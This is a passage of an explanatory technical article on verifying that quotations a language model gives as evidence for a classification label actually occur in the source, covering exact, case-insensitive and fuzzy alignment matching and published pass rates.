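# Checking the quotations a language model cites as evidence: string matching and human judgement of relevance

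## Classifiers that quote their evidence

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it a label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate mail. Engineers used to build each classifier separately by training it on many texts that people had sorted by hand. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can do the same work from written instructions, or prompts. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) reproduces several prompts for sorting the abstracts of medical articles. The prompts describe the model as an assistant "very good at text classification" and then describe the topic and the material. In some versions, the model first picks out phrases that bear on the quality of the article's evidence, and a later prompt includes those phrases.

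A prompt can also require the model to justify each label with a quotation from the source (the text that the model received). *Show Your Work* did this with reports of cancer trials, starting from 200 publications in six medical journals. The models received only titles and abstracts. A trial belonged under LOCAL if it admitted patients whose cancer had not spread, under METASTATIC if it admitted patients whose cancer had spread, and under both if it admitted both groups. The models had to support their choice with verbatim evidence.

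Quotations save time for people checking a classifier's labels. A nurse checking a "former smoker" label can read one sentence instead of nine pages, and *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) cites earlier work in which readers judged short, well-chosen passages faster and no less accurately. Quotations also help auditors review samples of old labels, and they give anyone appealing against a label a specific sentence to dispute. They are needed even when a classifier is highly accurate. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can score well on biomedical documents without basing its labels on the text, because titles and trial identifiers may prompt it to recall what it learned in training.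 Whatever the model relied on, a quotation at least gives the reader a passage in the source to check the label against.

### Presence and support

This three-sentence clinical note shows how a quotation can succeed or fail as evidence: "Patient denies chest pain. Her father had a heart attack at 52. She stopped smoking in March." A classifier might return these four outputs for it.

| | Supports the label | Does not support the label |
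|---|---|---|
| **Words occur in the source** | "She stopped smoking in March", for *former smoker* | "had a heart attack at 52", for *patient has had a heart attack* |
| **Words do not occur in the source** | "She quit smoking in March", for *former smoker* | "reports two heart attacks", for *family history of heart attack* |

The rows show whether a quotation is present in the source, and the columns show whether it supports the label. A quotation is present in the source, or genuine, if its words occur there, even if they don't support the label. It supports a label if, read on its own, it gives a reader reason to accept that label.

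The quotation "She stopped smoking in March" appears in the notes and supports its label. "Had a heart attack at 52" also appears in the notes, but it leaves out that the heart attack was her father's. A reader needs to know who had it before accepting that the patient did. Clinicians often drop the subject of a sentence in their notes, so a hurried reader might well assume the patient is meant and accept the label.

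"She quit smoking in March" has the opposite problem. That exact sentence isn't in the note, but the altered wording is true to the source and supports "former smoker" as well as the original does. Whether to reject it depends on the use. A synonym is acceptable in a reading aid but probably not in a document for a legal appeal.

The quotation "reports two heart attacks" is invented, and it would not support the family-history label even if it were real, because a patient's own heart attacks do not show a family history. The label happens to be correct anyway. If the label were "patient has had a heart attack", the same invented words would fully support it. A reader who saw only that label and the quotation would approve both, and only a search of the note would show that the quotation was invented.

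Searching the source for a quotation requires no understanding of English. If the source is a string *s* and the quotation is a string *q* of *m* characters, the quotation is present if *m* consecutive characters of *s* match *q*. A program can check every starting position in turn. In the note, it finds the 28 characters of "She stopped smoking in March" starting at character 65. "She quit smoking in March" matches only the first four characters at that position, and no other position gives a longer match. Someone must first decide which characters count as the same, and people disagree mostly about capitals and curly quotation marks. After that, the result depends only on the two strings.

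Comparing characters cannot show whether a quotation supports a label. The quotation "She stopped smoking in March" supports the label "former smoker" but has no word in common with it. The quotation "had a heart attack at 52" shares four consecutive words with the label "patient has had a heart attack" but does not support it. A judge has to understand the words to know that a person who stopped smoking used to smoke, and to notice that the second quotation leaves out who had the heart attack.

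### Why a model can misquote

People who mark evidence in a document usually highlight it, and a highlight can only contain words that are in the document. Jarolím and colleagues paid annotators to highlight passages in Czech and Slovak material that supported 186 claims. The language models in the same experiment had to write the passages out instead. The prompt required verbatim text, but no software enforced this, and the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, returned invalid output for 61.8% of the samples.

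A model can misquote its source because of how it generates text. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, writes the one with the highest score. The source raises the score of the token that comes next in the passage, but ordinary English usage also raises the scores of other tokens that would fit. After "She", the note makes "stopped" a strong candidate, but "quit" also fits a sentence about smoking.

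In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) subtracted the highest score among all the other tokens from the score of the correct source token. The model copies while this margin stays above zero. The margin was large in most correct copying, and errors clustered where it was close to zero. One model, copying a random key, wrote "p" instead of "P" in the middle of an otherwise perfect string because the margin had dipped just below zero. When asked to extract a laboratory procedure, a model stopped after the first sentence, at a full stop that looked like a natural end. Models also continued past the point where the passage should have ended.

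If a classifier gets a token wrong in the middle of a quotation, it misquotes the source. A quotation that starts late or stops early still matches the source word for word, but it may no longer support the label. For example, a quotation that starts late may read "Had a heart attack at 52", which omits who had the heart attack.

With no remedy applied, the three small open models that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced the requested passage exactly in 51.9% of cases on average, and in 62.3% when the passage was evidence from a scientific article. These figures exaggerate the danger of misquotation in classification, because the scoring accepted only one target passage and counted an exact copy of a neighbouring sentence as a failure. People also disagree about which passage is best. The two sets of human highlights that Jarolím and colleagues collected had an overlap score of 48, on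 a scale where 100 means identical selections.

Copying accuracy also depends on the text. The models tested in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) copied spans of recent research papers perfectly but made errors on randomised filler Latin, where the same words recur in different places. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in much stronger systems, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using long strings built from two symbols. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer and more repetitive. Their explanation is that models copy partly by position and partly by context. To copy by context, a model finds the last few tokens it has written in the source and writes whatever follows them there. This becomes unreliable when those tokens occur in several places. Ordinary prose is rarely this repetitive, but a clinical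 note with six sentences beginning "Patient denies" might cause a milder version of the problem.

*What Are the Facts?* (2025), which used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract statements of fact from criminal-court opinions, reports occasional invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms. Models can also add words from elsewhere in the prompt to a quotation. In one *RA-MTR* (2025) example, Llama-3 had to pick a line from a George Herbert poem to suit a given passage. The passage mentioned "sweet dewdrops", and Llama-3 changed the poem's "Sweet dews" to "Sweet dewdrops" in its quotation.

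### From extractive rationales to GopherCite

Researchers were building programs that give evidence for their outputs well before models could write that evidence out. A passage that a system selects from its input to justify its output is usually called an extractive rationale. Systems built to extract rationales typically select the passage by its position in the input, so they can't misquote it, and the only concern is whether they chose the right passage. Jarolím and colleagues name two collections of human-marked evidence from this work: FEVER (2018), which pairs general claims with sentences from Wikipedia, and SciFact (2020), which marks rationales in scientific abstracts.

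*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that writes an answer to a question and supports it with a quotation from a web page. GopherCite has 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A classifier could use the same structure, with a label in place of the answer. The team used software to ensure that the quotation was verbatim and people to decide whether it supported the answer.

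To create training data, the researchers gave the underlying model, Gopher, a few worked examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Paid raters picked out the good ones, and the researchers trained the model further on about 5,000 of these. After this short round of training, it quoted verbatim around 75% of the time on new material. The researchers then trained a reward model, a smaller network, on 33,242 rated pairs of answers to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Like the raters, it was given the quotation but not the whole document. They used its scores to train GopherCite by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well, and to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to a question.

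To deal with the remaining misquotations, the researchers restricted which tokens the model could write inside a quotation. A program blocked every token that would not begin or continue an unbroken stretch of the retrieved documents. If the document were the clinical note and the model had already quoted "She", it could not write "quit" next. The software was an unfinished prototype, so the team also penalised any quotation that did not match the documents during reinforcement learning.

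Human raters judged the answers using written definitions. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question. It was supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", and a rater who needed any further information had to mark it unsupported. Under that rule, "had a heart attack at 52" fails because the rater would have to ask whose heart attack it was. Raters could not look anything up. Those who supplied the training data first had to agree with the researchers' judgements at least 85% of the time. In the evaluations, several people rated each answer and the majority decided.

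Raters judged 80% of the answers from the best version of GopherCite to be both plausible and supported on 115 short factual questions, and 67% on 121 questions that called for an explanation, taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". When the system declined to answer the about 30% of questions on which its reward score was lowest, these figures rose above 90% and 80% respectively.

The comparison conditions show the difference between presence and support more clearly than the headline scores do. For the factual questions, Menick and colleagues also paired correct human-written answers with different genuine passages from Wikipedia. Raters approved 83.5% of the pairs when the passage was evidence chosen by human annotators, 51.3% when it was the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, 19.1% when it was the first sentence of the article, and 3.5% when it was a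 random sentence from the article. The answers were the same in each condition, and every passage would have passed a check for presence. Some of the gap must come from length, since the annotators usually chose a paragraph and the other conditions used a single sentence, but length cannot explain the differences among the single-sentence conditions.

Constrained writing alone did not help much either. When the researchers gave Gopher worked examples and the constraint but not the further training, raters approved only 20.7% of its answers to the explanatory questions. Weak answers explain part of the low score, since raters had to find an answer plausible as well as supported. But a constraint that ensures accurate copying cannot make the model choose the right sentence to copy.

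Menick and colleagues needed the constraint because worked examples in a prompt did not reliably get Gopher to quote verbatim, especially at length. Most large models no longer have this problem. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models written instructions but no extra training. Eleven of them attached a verbatim quotation, allowing for small formatting differences, to more than 90% of the claims in their answers. The other three were all small models.

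## Exact and case-insensitive matching

When Zhang, Chen and colleagues counted verbatim quotations, they allowed for small formatting differences. Anyone who writes a program to check quotations must decide which differences to allow, because a faithful copy can differ from its source by a capital letter, a line break or a curly apostrophe. Allowing too few leads to false rejections, where the program fails quotations a reader would accept as faithful, and allowing too many leads to false acceptances, where it passes quotations a reader would call altered or misattributed.

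### The substring test

The standard method is to normalise the quotation and the source, which means rewriting both by the same rules *N*, and then search for the quotation in the source. The program accepts a quotation *q* from a source *s* if and only if *N*(*q*) occurs unbroken in *N*(*s*). *N* changes nothing for an exact match and removes the difference between upper-case and lower-case letters for a case-insensitive one.

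Suppose a model reads the clinical note about the woman who stopped smoking and returns "Stopped smoking in March". The exact test fails because the sentence in the note begins with "She", so "stopped" has a small "s". If the program first converts both strings to lower case, it finds "stopped smoking in march" and accepts the quotation. Converting only the quotation would not work, because "march" would not match the "March" in the note.

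Engineers can add more steps one at a time. In each row of this table, the quotation does not match until the program applies the step in the left column.

| Step added | Words in the source | Quotation that now passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore case | PATIENT DENIES CHEST PAIN | Patient denies chest pain |
| Turn each run of spaces and line breaks into one space | stopped smoking (line break) in March | stopped smoking in March |
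| Use one Unicode form | Sjögren, with "o" and the two dots stored separately | Sjögren, with "ö" stored as one character |
| Use one style of quotation mark and dash | the patient’s father, aged 50–55 | the patient's father, aged 50-55 |
| Delete everything except letters and digits | C57/BL6 mice | C57BL/6 mice |

Line breaks cause trouble mostly in text extracted from PDF files, where every printed line may end in one. Accented letters cause trouble because Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, has one number for "ö" but also lets software build the letter from a plain "o" and a separate mark. The two versions look identical on a screen but don't match. Unicode defines standard ways to convert text to one version or the other, and either works if the program applies it to both strings. These conversions don't change curly quotation marks or most dashes, so the program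 needs its own list of substitutions for those.

Deleting everything except letters and digits is the crudest step. Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, found the mouse strain C57BL/6 misspelled as "C57/BL6" in a public database. If a model corrected the slash while quoting, its quotation would fail every test in the table except the last, which uses this deletion. But the deletion also makes "1.5 mg" match "15 mg", and "p < 0.05" match "p > 0.05".

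Most of these steps cannot make a passing quotation fail. If the source contains the quotation *q*, it consists of some text *a*, then *q*, then some text *b*. A rule *N* that rewrites each character without regard to its neighbours turns this into *N*(*a*)*N*(*q*)*N*(*b*), which still contains *N*(*q*). Adding such a rule can therefore remove false rejections and create false acceptances, but it cannot remove false acceptances. A rule that depends on neighbouring characters can make a passing quotation fail. For example, if the source stores "fiancé" as "fiance" plus a separate accent, the misspelt quotation "fiance" passes the exact test, but it correctly fails once the program has joined the accent to its letter.

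It makes sense to run the strictest test first and record the step at which each quotation matched. A reviewer can then quickly accept a quotation that differed from the source only by a line break, and look more carefully at one that matched only after the program removed its decimal points.

### What ignoring case repairs

Models change capitals most obviously at the edges of a quotation. A model that starts quoting in the middle of a sentence may capitalise the first word to make the quotation look complete, as in "Stopped smoking in March". It may also put the first word of a sentence in lower case, as in "she stopped smoking in March", because the quotation falls in the middle of the model's own sentence. Neither change affects the meaning.

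Headings and all-capital text cause more false rejections, because a model may change the case of nearly every letter rather than just one. Some hospital systems print whole reports in capitals, and contracts often put limits on liability in capitals. A model asked to quote "PAST MEDICAL HISTORY: TYPE 2 DIABETES" may return it in sentence case, and the exact test then fails at the second letter.

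Models also correct capitals. If a doctor typed "crohn's disease", a model may write "Crohn's disease", since the capital is far more common in the text it learned from. Jarolím and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the models to keep the original's grammatical errors and not to change any character, specifically mentioning capitalisation. The correction does no harm to a reader who wants to know whether the doctor recorded the disease.

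W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2021), a note on string matching from the organisation that sets web standards, recommends considering case-insensitive matching where case varies without affecting meaning, and gives searching a document as the main example. Most writing systems, including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Indian scripts, have no capitals, so ignoring case changes nothing in text written only in them.

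### Differences that remain

Case-insensitive matching still fails when a word is hyphenated across two lines. If the source has "hyper-" at the end of one line and "tension" at the start of the next, the model will probably quote "hypertension". Replacing the line break with a space leaves "hyper- tension", which still does not match. A program can delete any hyphen just before a line break and join the two halves, but this also turns "follow-up" into "followup" when the line ends at that hyphen. Deleting all hyphens and spaces from both strings lets both words match, but has the drawback described above.

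PDF files also contain ligatures, which are joined letters stored as one character. The "ﬁ" in "ﬁbrillation" may be a single character, while a model writes "f" and "i" separately, so an exact match fails. The cause is hard to find by eye because the two words look the same.

Escaped characters are another hidden difference. Some characters have a special meaning in a file format, so software writes them differently when they appear in ordinary text. In JSON, a common format for storing data, a double quotation mark inside a text becomes a backslash followed by the quotation mark, and a line break becomes a backslash followed by the letter "n". On web pages, "&" may appear as "&amp;amp;". The model often receives the decoded text, but a program may search the stored version. Decoding the source before the search fixes this. Deleting punctuation instead works poorly, because it removes the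 backslash from an encoded line break but leaves a stray "n".

Lawyers mark the changes they make to quotations. Under the Bluebook, the main American guide to legal citation, a writer who capitalizes a lower-case letter puts the capital in square brackets. A judge's "where a plaintiff fails to respond" becomes "[W]here a plaintiff fails to respond" at the start of a lawyer's sentence. Brackets also enclose substituted words, as in "[the defendant] left" for "he left", and an empty pair shows that the writer has dropped letters from the end of a word.

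A case-insensitive search for "[w]here" fails because the judge's sentence has no brackets. If the program deletes the bracket characters and ignores case, it finds the quotation. This works for changed capitals but not for "[the defendant] left", since the judge didn't write "the defendant" there. In that case, the program has to search separately for the words on either side of the brackets, much as it would for a quotation with an ellipsis.

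No normalisation rule removes the difference between a word and its synonym, and normally none should. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, created misquotations for a test of legal citation checkers by replacing one or two words of a real quotation with words of similar meaning. In one example, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". The quotation begins with a bracketed capital, which a program can handle by deleting brackets and ignoring case. That program would pass the original and fail the altered version, as it should for a document that a court will read.

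Liu and colleagues used language models with search tools to find altered quotations. GPT-5 found 95.2% of them, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged across all types of error were actually wrong. A substring test would find nearly all of the altered quotations with very little compute, but it would need the full text of the right court opinion, and 19.9% of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

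### Lower-casing and case folding

Programmers often ignore case by converting both strings to lower case. This works for English but fails for the German word for "street", which is usually spelled "Straße" but traditionally becomes "STRASSE" in capitals, with "SS" replacing "ß". UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding* shows that lower-casing the two spellings in Python gives "straße" and "strasse". These do not match because "ß" is already a lower-case letter, so lower-casing does not change it.

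Unicode defines case folding as a conversion for comparing text rather than displaying it. For most letters it gives the same result as lower-casing. Full case folding can also replace one character with several, so "ß" becomes "ss", and "Straße" and "STRASSE" both become "strasse". Simple case folding always replaces one character with one character, for programs that need to keep a string the same length, and it leaves "ß" unchanged. W3C considers the simple version unsuitable for the web.

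Full case folding also repairs some ligatures. Summerfield (2015), in *Further improve casefold documentation*, noticed that Python's case-folding function expands a joined "fi" into two letters, which its documentation did not mention. A recipe from the same discussion on Python's bug tracker alternates case folding with a Unicode conversion that replaces special versions of characters with plain ones. This catches many more variants, but it also converts raised digits to ordinary ones, so a quotation that reads "105 cells" matches a source that reads "10⁵ cells".

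Because case folding can change the length of a string, the 65th character of the folded source may not come from the 65th character of the original. A program that highlights the matching words for a reader therefore has to record which original character each folded character came from.

W3C warns that case folding removes information that a program cannot recover afterwards, since "ss" in German does not always stand for "ß". The loss can matter in a medical record. "Alkohol in Maßen" means alcohol in moderation, and "Alkohol in Massen" means alcohol in huge quantities. Full case folding makes the two phrases identical, so a checker that uses it to correctly match "Straße" with "STRASSE" would also accept a quotation that changes moderate drinking to heavy drinking. Plain lower-casing keeps the two phrases distinct.

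No single set of case-folding rules suits every language. Turkish has a dotted "i", whose capital is "İ", and a dotless "ı", whose capital is "I", but Unicode's default rules turn "I" into the dotted "i". Under these rules, the city name "Diyarbakır" does not match "DİYARBAKIR", the same name in capitals. The rules also match "KIR", which is "kır" (countryside) in capitals, with "kir" (dirt). A program that knows the source is in Turkish can use Turkish rules instead.

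### When capitals carry meaning

Case-insensitive matching wrongly accepts a quotation when the model has changed the capitalization in a way that alters the meaning. Suppose a newspaper report contains the sentence "The minister told us companies would pay the tax." A model labels the report *tax on American firms* and quotes "US companies would pay the tax". Exact matching rejects this quotation, but case-insensitive matching accepts it. Case-insensitive matching would also find "Patient has had AIDS" in a note that reads "Patient has had aids fitted in both ears".

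Scientific notation has many pairs of terms that differ only in case. In fruit-fly genetics, *dl* is the gene called dorsal and *Dl* is the gene called Delta. Writers usually put human gene symbols in capitals and capitalise only the first letter of mouse symbols, so a model that changes "Brca1" to "BRCA1" has changed the species the gene belongs to. Five megawatts (5 MW) is a billion times as much power as five milliwatts (5 mW).

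Rogic and colleagues built a simple program to compare with their language models. It searched experiment records for the names of mouse strains and ignored case, so they had to remove NOR and CAST from its list to keep it from matching the words "nor" and "cast". The risk of a false match is greatest for single names like these. A ten-word quotation is falsely accepted only if the other nine words match too, so the model must have copied the right passage but changed a capital that affects the meaning.

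I expect such cases to be rare in ordinary prose, but Rogic and colleagues did not count them. Even if they are rare on average, they could still be a problem for someone classifying gene studies.

### Errors that every substring test shares

Both the exact and case-insensitive tests also make false acceptances that have nothing to do with case, most plainly when quotations are very short. In 2,000 characters of random letters and spaces, a given two-character string appears about 2.7 times on average, while a given five-character string has about one chance in 7,000 of appearing at all. Real text is far more repetitive. The words "history of" occur in many clinical notes, so finding them is almost no evidence that the model was copying. Because short strings match so easily, Rogic and colleagues left names of fewer than three characters out of their search program.

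A quotation can also match part of a longer word. "Active disease" occurs in "inactive disease", and "rash" occurs in "crash". The program can prevent this by requiring the match to begin and end at word boundaries. That rule does not work for Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and it cannot be applied once the program has deleted all spaces and punctuation. The mouse strain A/J then becomes "aj", which occurs in "major".

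The program must also search the right document. If a prompt contains notes on two patients, "She stopped smoking in March" may be a genuine quotation from one patient's notes but not from the other's. Searching the whole prompt would have passed Llama-3's altered line of George Herbert, because "sweet dewdrops" appeared in the prompt, but outside the poem.

A quotation can match text in the right document and still be attributed to the wrong person. For example, a court might write, "The defendant argues that the search was unlawful", and then reject the argument. The quotation "the search was unlawful" would pass every test in this section even if the model attributed it to the court, because comparing characters can't show whose view the words express.

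### How often quotations pass

Published results range from more than 98% of quotations passing to 61.8% of outputs failing. Much of that difference arises because teams searched different material and compared strings more or less strictly.

Rogic and colleagues measured the effect of strictness. They asked models to identify the mouse strains or cell lines used in gene-expression experiments and to support each answer with verbatim quotations. The models read the public record of each experiment and, if available, the published article's title, abstract and methods. The researchers then applied two tests to the quotations from four models for a sample of 500 experiments. The strict test ignored case and differences in spacing, and the looser test also deleted every character that was not a letter or digit.

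All four models scored above 98% on the looser test, which ignores punctuation. GPT-4o and Anthropic's smaller model Haiku did notably worse than the others at verbatim copying, and the researchers write that these two tended to summarise. But a summary changes the words, so it would fail the looser test too. Fewer than 2% of the quotations failed that test, so any strict failures beyond that share came from punctuation or spacing. The researchers' examples include a hyphen in place of a dash, an added full stop, and several lines run together.

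Although pass rates were high, GPT-4o identified the strains correctly in only 77% of the full set of 6,013 mouse experiments. In one experiment it gave the strain as FVB/NJ, although the text said only FVB, a less specific name. Its quotation accurately gave the name as FVB, so a curator could spot the mistake by comparing the quotation with the label. Rogic and colleagues report that the quotations were reliable in other cases of this kind too. When a label is a name that should appear in the text, a program could make the same comparison and flag any label missing from its quotation. This check would not work for a label such as "former smoker", which the source may support in different words.

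The choice of search text mattered more in a much larger database. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026), a model extracted traits such as adult size, light needs and toxicity from Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 plants, aquatic species and exotic pets, and supplied a quotation with each value. During extraction, a filter rejected 1,025,226 values because their quotations were not exact substrings of the description. This was about 15% of the values the model offered, excluding abstentions.

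Wang later searched for the stored quotations again and found 4,891,357 of 5,427,588, or 90.12%. The other 536,231 failed even though, by Wang's account, every stored record had already passed the filter. Wang gives two explanations. The second search used descriptions with a backslash before each double quotation mark, so quotations containing that mark did not match. It also covered only the main description, while 246,041 records had taken their evidence from a separate summary card.

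One trait, whether an international treaty restricts trade in the species, produced 198,840 of the failures. Its evidence usually came from the card. Without that trait, the pass rate rises to 93.49%. Even if every quotation from the card failed, 290,190 failures would remain unexplained, and Wang does not count how many involved a backslash. The figures therefore show that the search produced many false rejections, but not how many real misquotations remained.

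The database stored the quotations under a setting that ignores case, so Wang's search may have been looser than "verbatim" suggests. This probably made little difference to the result, because Chinese characters have no upper or lower case. The quotations' length is a greater concern, since they averaged 17 characters and some were only a few characters long. Wang also read 100 records and judged that the quotation supported the value in all of them, but Wang was the only rater and had designed the system.

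In the Czech and Slovak fact-checking experiment, 61.8% of Mixtral 8x7B's outputs failed. One output could contain several quotations, so this is not the percentage of quotations that failed. Jarolím and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to passages that the models did not copy verbatim, but they do not define exactly what they count as "invalid". The total may also include malformed lists, since the models had to return their quotations as a JSON list and the researchers suggest software that enforces the output format as one remedy.

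If the check was as strict as the prompt, correcting the capitalization of a single letter would have made an output invalid. The paper does not report a looser test, so the 61.8% cannot be read as the rate at which models invented quotations. Model size alone did not determine the results. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) produced about as many invalid outputs as DeepSeek-R1 (685 billion), and the best model was Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). All were open models released by 2025.

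False rejections can also distort other measurements. Jarolím and colleagues compared the models' selections with human highlights only where the output was valid. They warn that this may have excluded the harder texts and made some models look better than they were.

### What a pass and a fail establish

A pass shows that the quotation appears in the searched text as one unbroken string, apart from any differences the program was told to ignore. Anyone reporting a pass rate should therefore name those differences. For example, "Ninety-eight per cent of quotations were verbatim" is misleading if the program deleted all the decimal points before matching. A pass does not show who said the words, whether they support the label or whether they are true. In Wang's database, another language model had written the descriptions, so an extractor could quote a false statement exactly.

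A fail means only that the program did not find the quotation in the text it searched, under the rules it used. The model may have invented the words, swapped in a synonym or joined two separate sentences. The program may also have searched the wrong field or a badly converted PDF. Liu and colleagues found that a checker can easily mistake a correct citation for a false one when a database has no record of it. Their test material included 132 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others by searching elsewhere.

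## Approximate matching and quoting by position

Normalisation removes only the differences that a programmer anticipated. Models also make other changes, so some designers accept any quotation that is similar enough to a passage in the source. Others have the model give the position of a passage and let a program copy the text.

### Why some designers gave up exact matching

*SAFEPASSAGE* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that extracts dates, places and judges' names from Canadian refugee decisions, with a quotation for each. Even with the best models, 5–10% of quotations did not match the source exactly. The most accurate model, o4-mini, altered about 5% of its quotations, and the least accurate, Llama 4 Scout, altered 42%. The models silently corrected scanning errors, misspellings and capitalization, so that "o ctober 2007" in the file became "October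 2007" in the quotation. Models also occasionally added or dropped words, and one turned "in chamb ers" into the French "in chambres".

Models also change the text of old documents when copying it. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025) used models to mark names in historical texts and reports that the models corrected supposed mistakes and changed hyphenation. Its search program found every name by allowing one wrong character in every five.

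Newer models copy clean text much better. In the tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 reproduced 99.5% of its quotations from medical guidelines character for character, Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced all of them, and GPT-5.4 reproduced 94.3%. But GPT-5.4 did far worse in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), where it had to quote parents from transcripts. Only 46.9% of its quotations matched with spaces removed, and 59.4% with punctuation ignored too. The test covered ten interviews, and the paper says the rates partly reflect how each model interpreted the instruction to quote. Still, a model that copies guidelines almost perfectly may not do the same with transcripts.

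### Scoring by alignment

SafePassage compares a quotation with its source by lining up their characters, using a method called Smith–Waterman alignment. The program builds a grid with one row for each character of the quotation and one column for each character of the source. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the best score for any alignment that ends at those two characters:

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *m*, *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − *g*, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − *g*}

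Here *m* is the score for pairing the two characters and *g* is the penalty for skipping one. Suppose *m* is 1 if the characters match and −1 if they differ, and *g* is 1. The zero lets an alignment start anywhere in either text. When the grid is full, the program finds the highest-scoring cell and traces the path back from it until the score falls to zero. That path is the best alignment. If it has *L* positions and the characters match at *M* of them, the similarity score is *M*/*L*.

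Barrow and colleagues give this example, in which dashes mark characters missing from the quotation:

```
source      date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012
quotation   date--- of hearing January 17, 2012
```

The alignment has 35 positions. Three are gaps and one pairs "j" with "J", so 31 match and the score is 31/35 = 0.886. The changes are harmless, since the quotation gives the same date for the same event.

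Now suppose a medical record states that a patient did not report chest pain, and the model leaves out one word:

```
source      The patient did not report chest pain during exercise
quotation   The patient did ----report chest pain during exercise
```

This alignment has 53 positions and 49 matches, so the score is 49/53 = 0.925. The quotation missing "not" means the opposite of the record, but it scores higher than the harmless hearing-date quotation, so any threshold low enough to accept the hearing date accepts both. Ignoring case raises the hearing-date score only to 32/35 = 0.914, which is still lower.

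A very strict threshold would reject both quotations, but it would still accept a long enough quotation that had lost a "not". Dropping "not" and a space removes four characters however long the passage is, so the score stays at or above a threshold *t* whenever the passage has at least 4/(1 − *t*) characters. That is 10 characters at a threshold of 0.6, 20 at 0.8 and 80 at 0.95. No threshold on this score can separate harmless changes from harmful ones, because the score doesn't account for which characters changed.

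The score also depends on the penalties. If each skipped character loses four points instead of one, the best alignment no longer bridges the gap. It covers only the 34 characters after the missing word, all of which match, so the reversed sentence scores a perfect 1. An invented quotation can also score 1 this way. With one-point penalties, "reports two heart attacks" aligns with the clinical note about the woman who stopped smoking only at " heart attack", where all 13 characters match. A designer can prevent this by also requiring the alignment to cover most of the quotation, since here it covers 13 of 25 characters.

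After the alignment, SafePassage passes on the matching source text instead of the model's version. This is a useful safeguard because, if the alignment spans the gap, whoever judges the evidence sees the missing "not".

### The thresholds in use

SafePassage accepts a score of 0.6 or more, which can let through large omissions. In one of its published examples, a court file lists hearings on 2 February and 24 July 2012, and the model's quotation omits the February date. The program still aligned the two texts. The formula gives a score of 35/52, or 0.67.

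Chapman and Lassmann (2026) set a higher threshold of 0.8 in *Interaction-finder*. Their program searches biomedical articles for links, such as those between genes and diseases, and supports each link with quotations. To check a quotation, it normalises both texts, finds the most similar passage in the article and aligns the two word by word. If the quotation scores at least 0.75 but less than 0.8, the program identifies the likely mistake and sends the quotation back to the model with a suggested correction. The new version must reach 0.8. This keeps some quotations that the program would otherwise discard, although the program could simply copy the passage, since it has already found it.

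The model supplied about 200,000 quotations across 60 topics, and the program located 98% of them. On a single topic, the program failed to locate 13% of the quotations from GPT-5-nano, 2% from GPT-5-mini and 1% from GPT-5. Chapman and Lassmann also read one extraction from each topic. In 54 of the 60, the passage named both items and supported the link between them. The six failures are too few to give a precise rate, but they suggest that unsupported links were more common in this system than quotations the program couldn't find.

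*mimeo* (2026), which turns experts' public writing into instructions for AI agents, uses a matching threshold of 0.82 and calls a matched quotation "attested" instead of "verified". It accepts quotations under 20 characters without checking them, because short strings are hard to match reliably. None of the 311 quotations in its logged sample was that short, but the rule would accept an invented quotation such as "two heart attacks". *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) uses 0.95 to allow for small differences such as the style of quotation marks, a threshold chosen by inspecting outputs at several values.

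These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the programs measure similarity in different ways. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) counts changed tokens and allows changes of up to 15% of the quotation's length, with a maximum of ten. If each word is one token, the eight-word reversed chest-pain sentence may contain 1.2 changes, so the rule wrongly accepts it with "not" missing. The six-word hearing date may contain 0.9 changes, so the rule wrongly rejects it for having "date" instead of "date(s)".

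The threshold also affects published error rates. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports that 7.74% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's quotations counted as hallucinated at a threshold of 0.8, but only 6.14% of the same quotations did at 0.7.

Designers can test a threshold on examples that people have checked. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) did this for the titles of cited papers, using 115 citations. Twenty-four invented citations passed at a threshold of 0.8. Eight passed at 0.9, but the number of real citations rejected rose from one to three. Raising the threshold to 0.95 rejected more real titles over details such as a missing subtitle and did not improve overall accuracy.

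### Tolerance, strictness and a compromise

The argument for tolerance is that false rejections discard good results. When SafePassage rejects a quotation, it also discards the date or name that the quotation supports. These losses would be most common in badly scanned files, so an archive could end up with fewer labels for its oldest documents.

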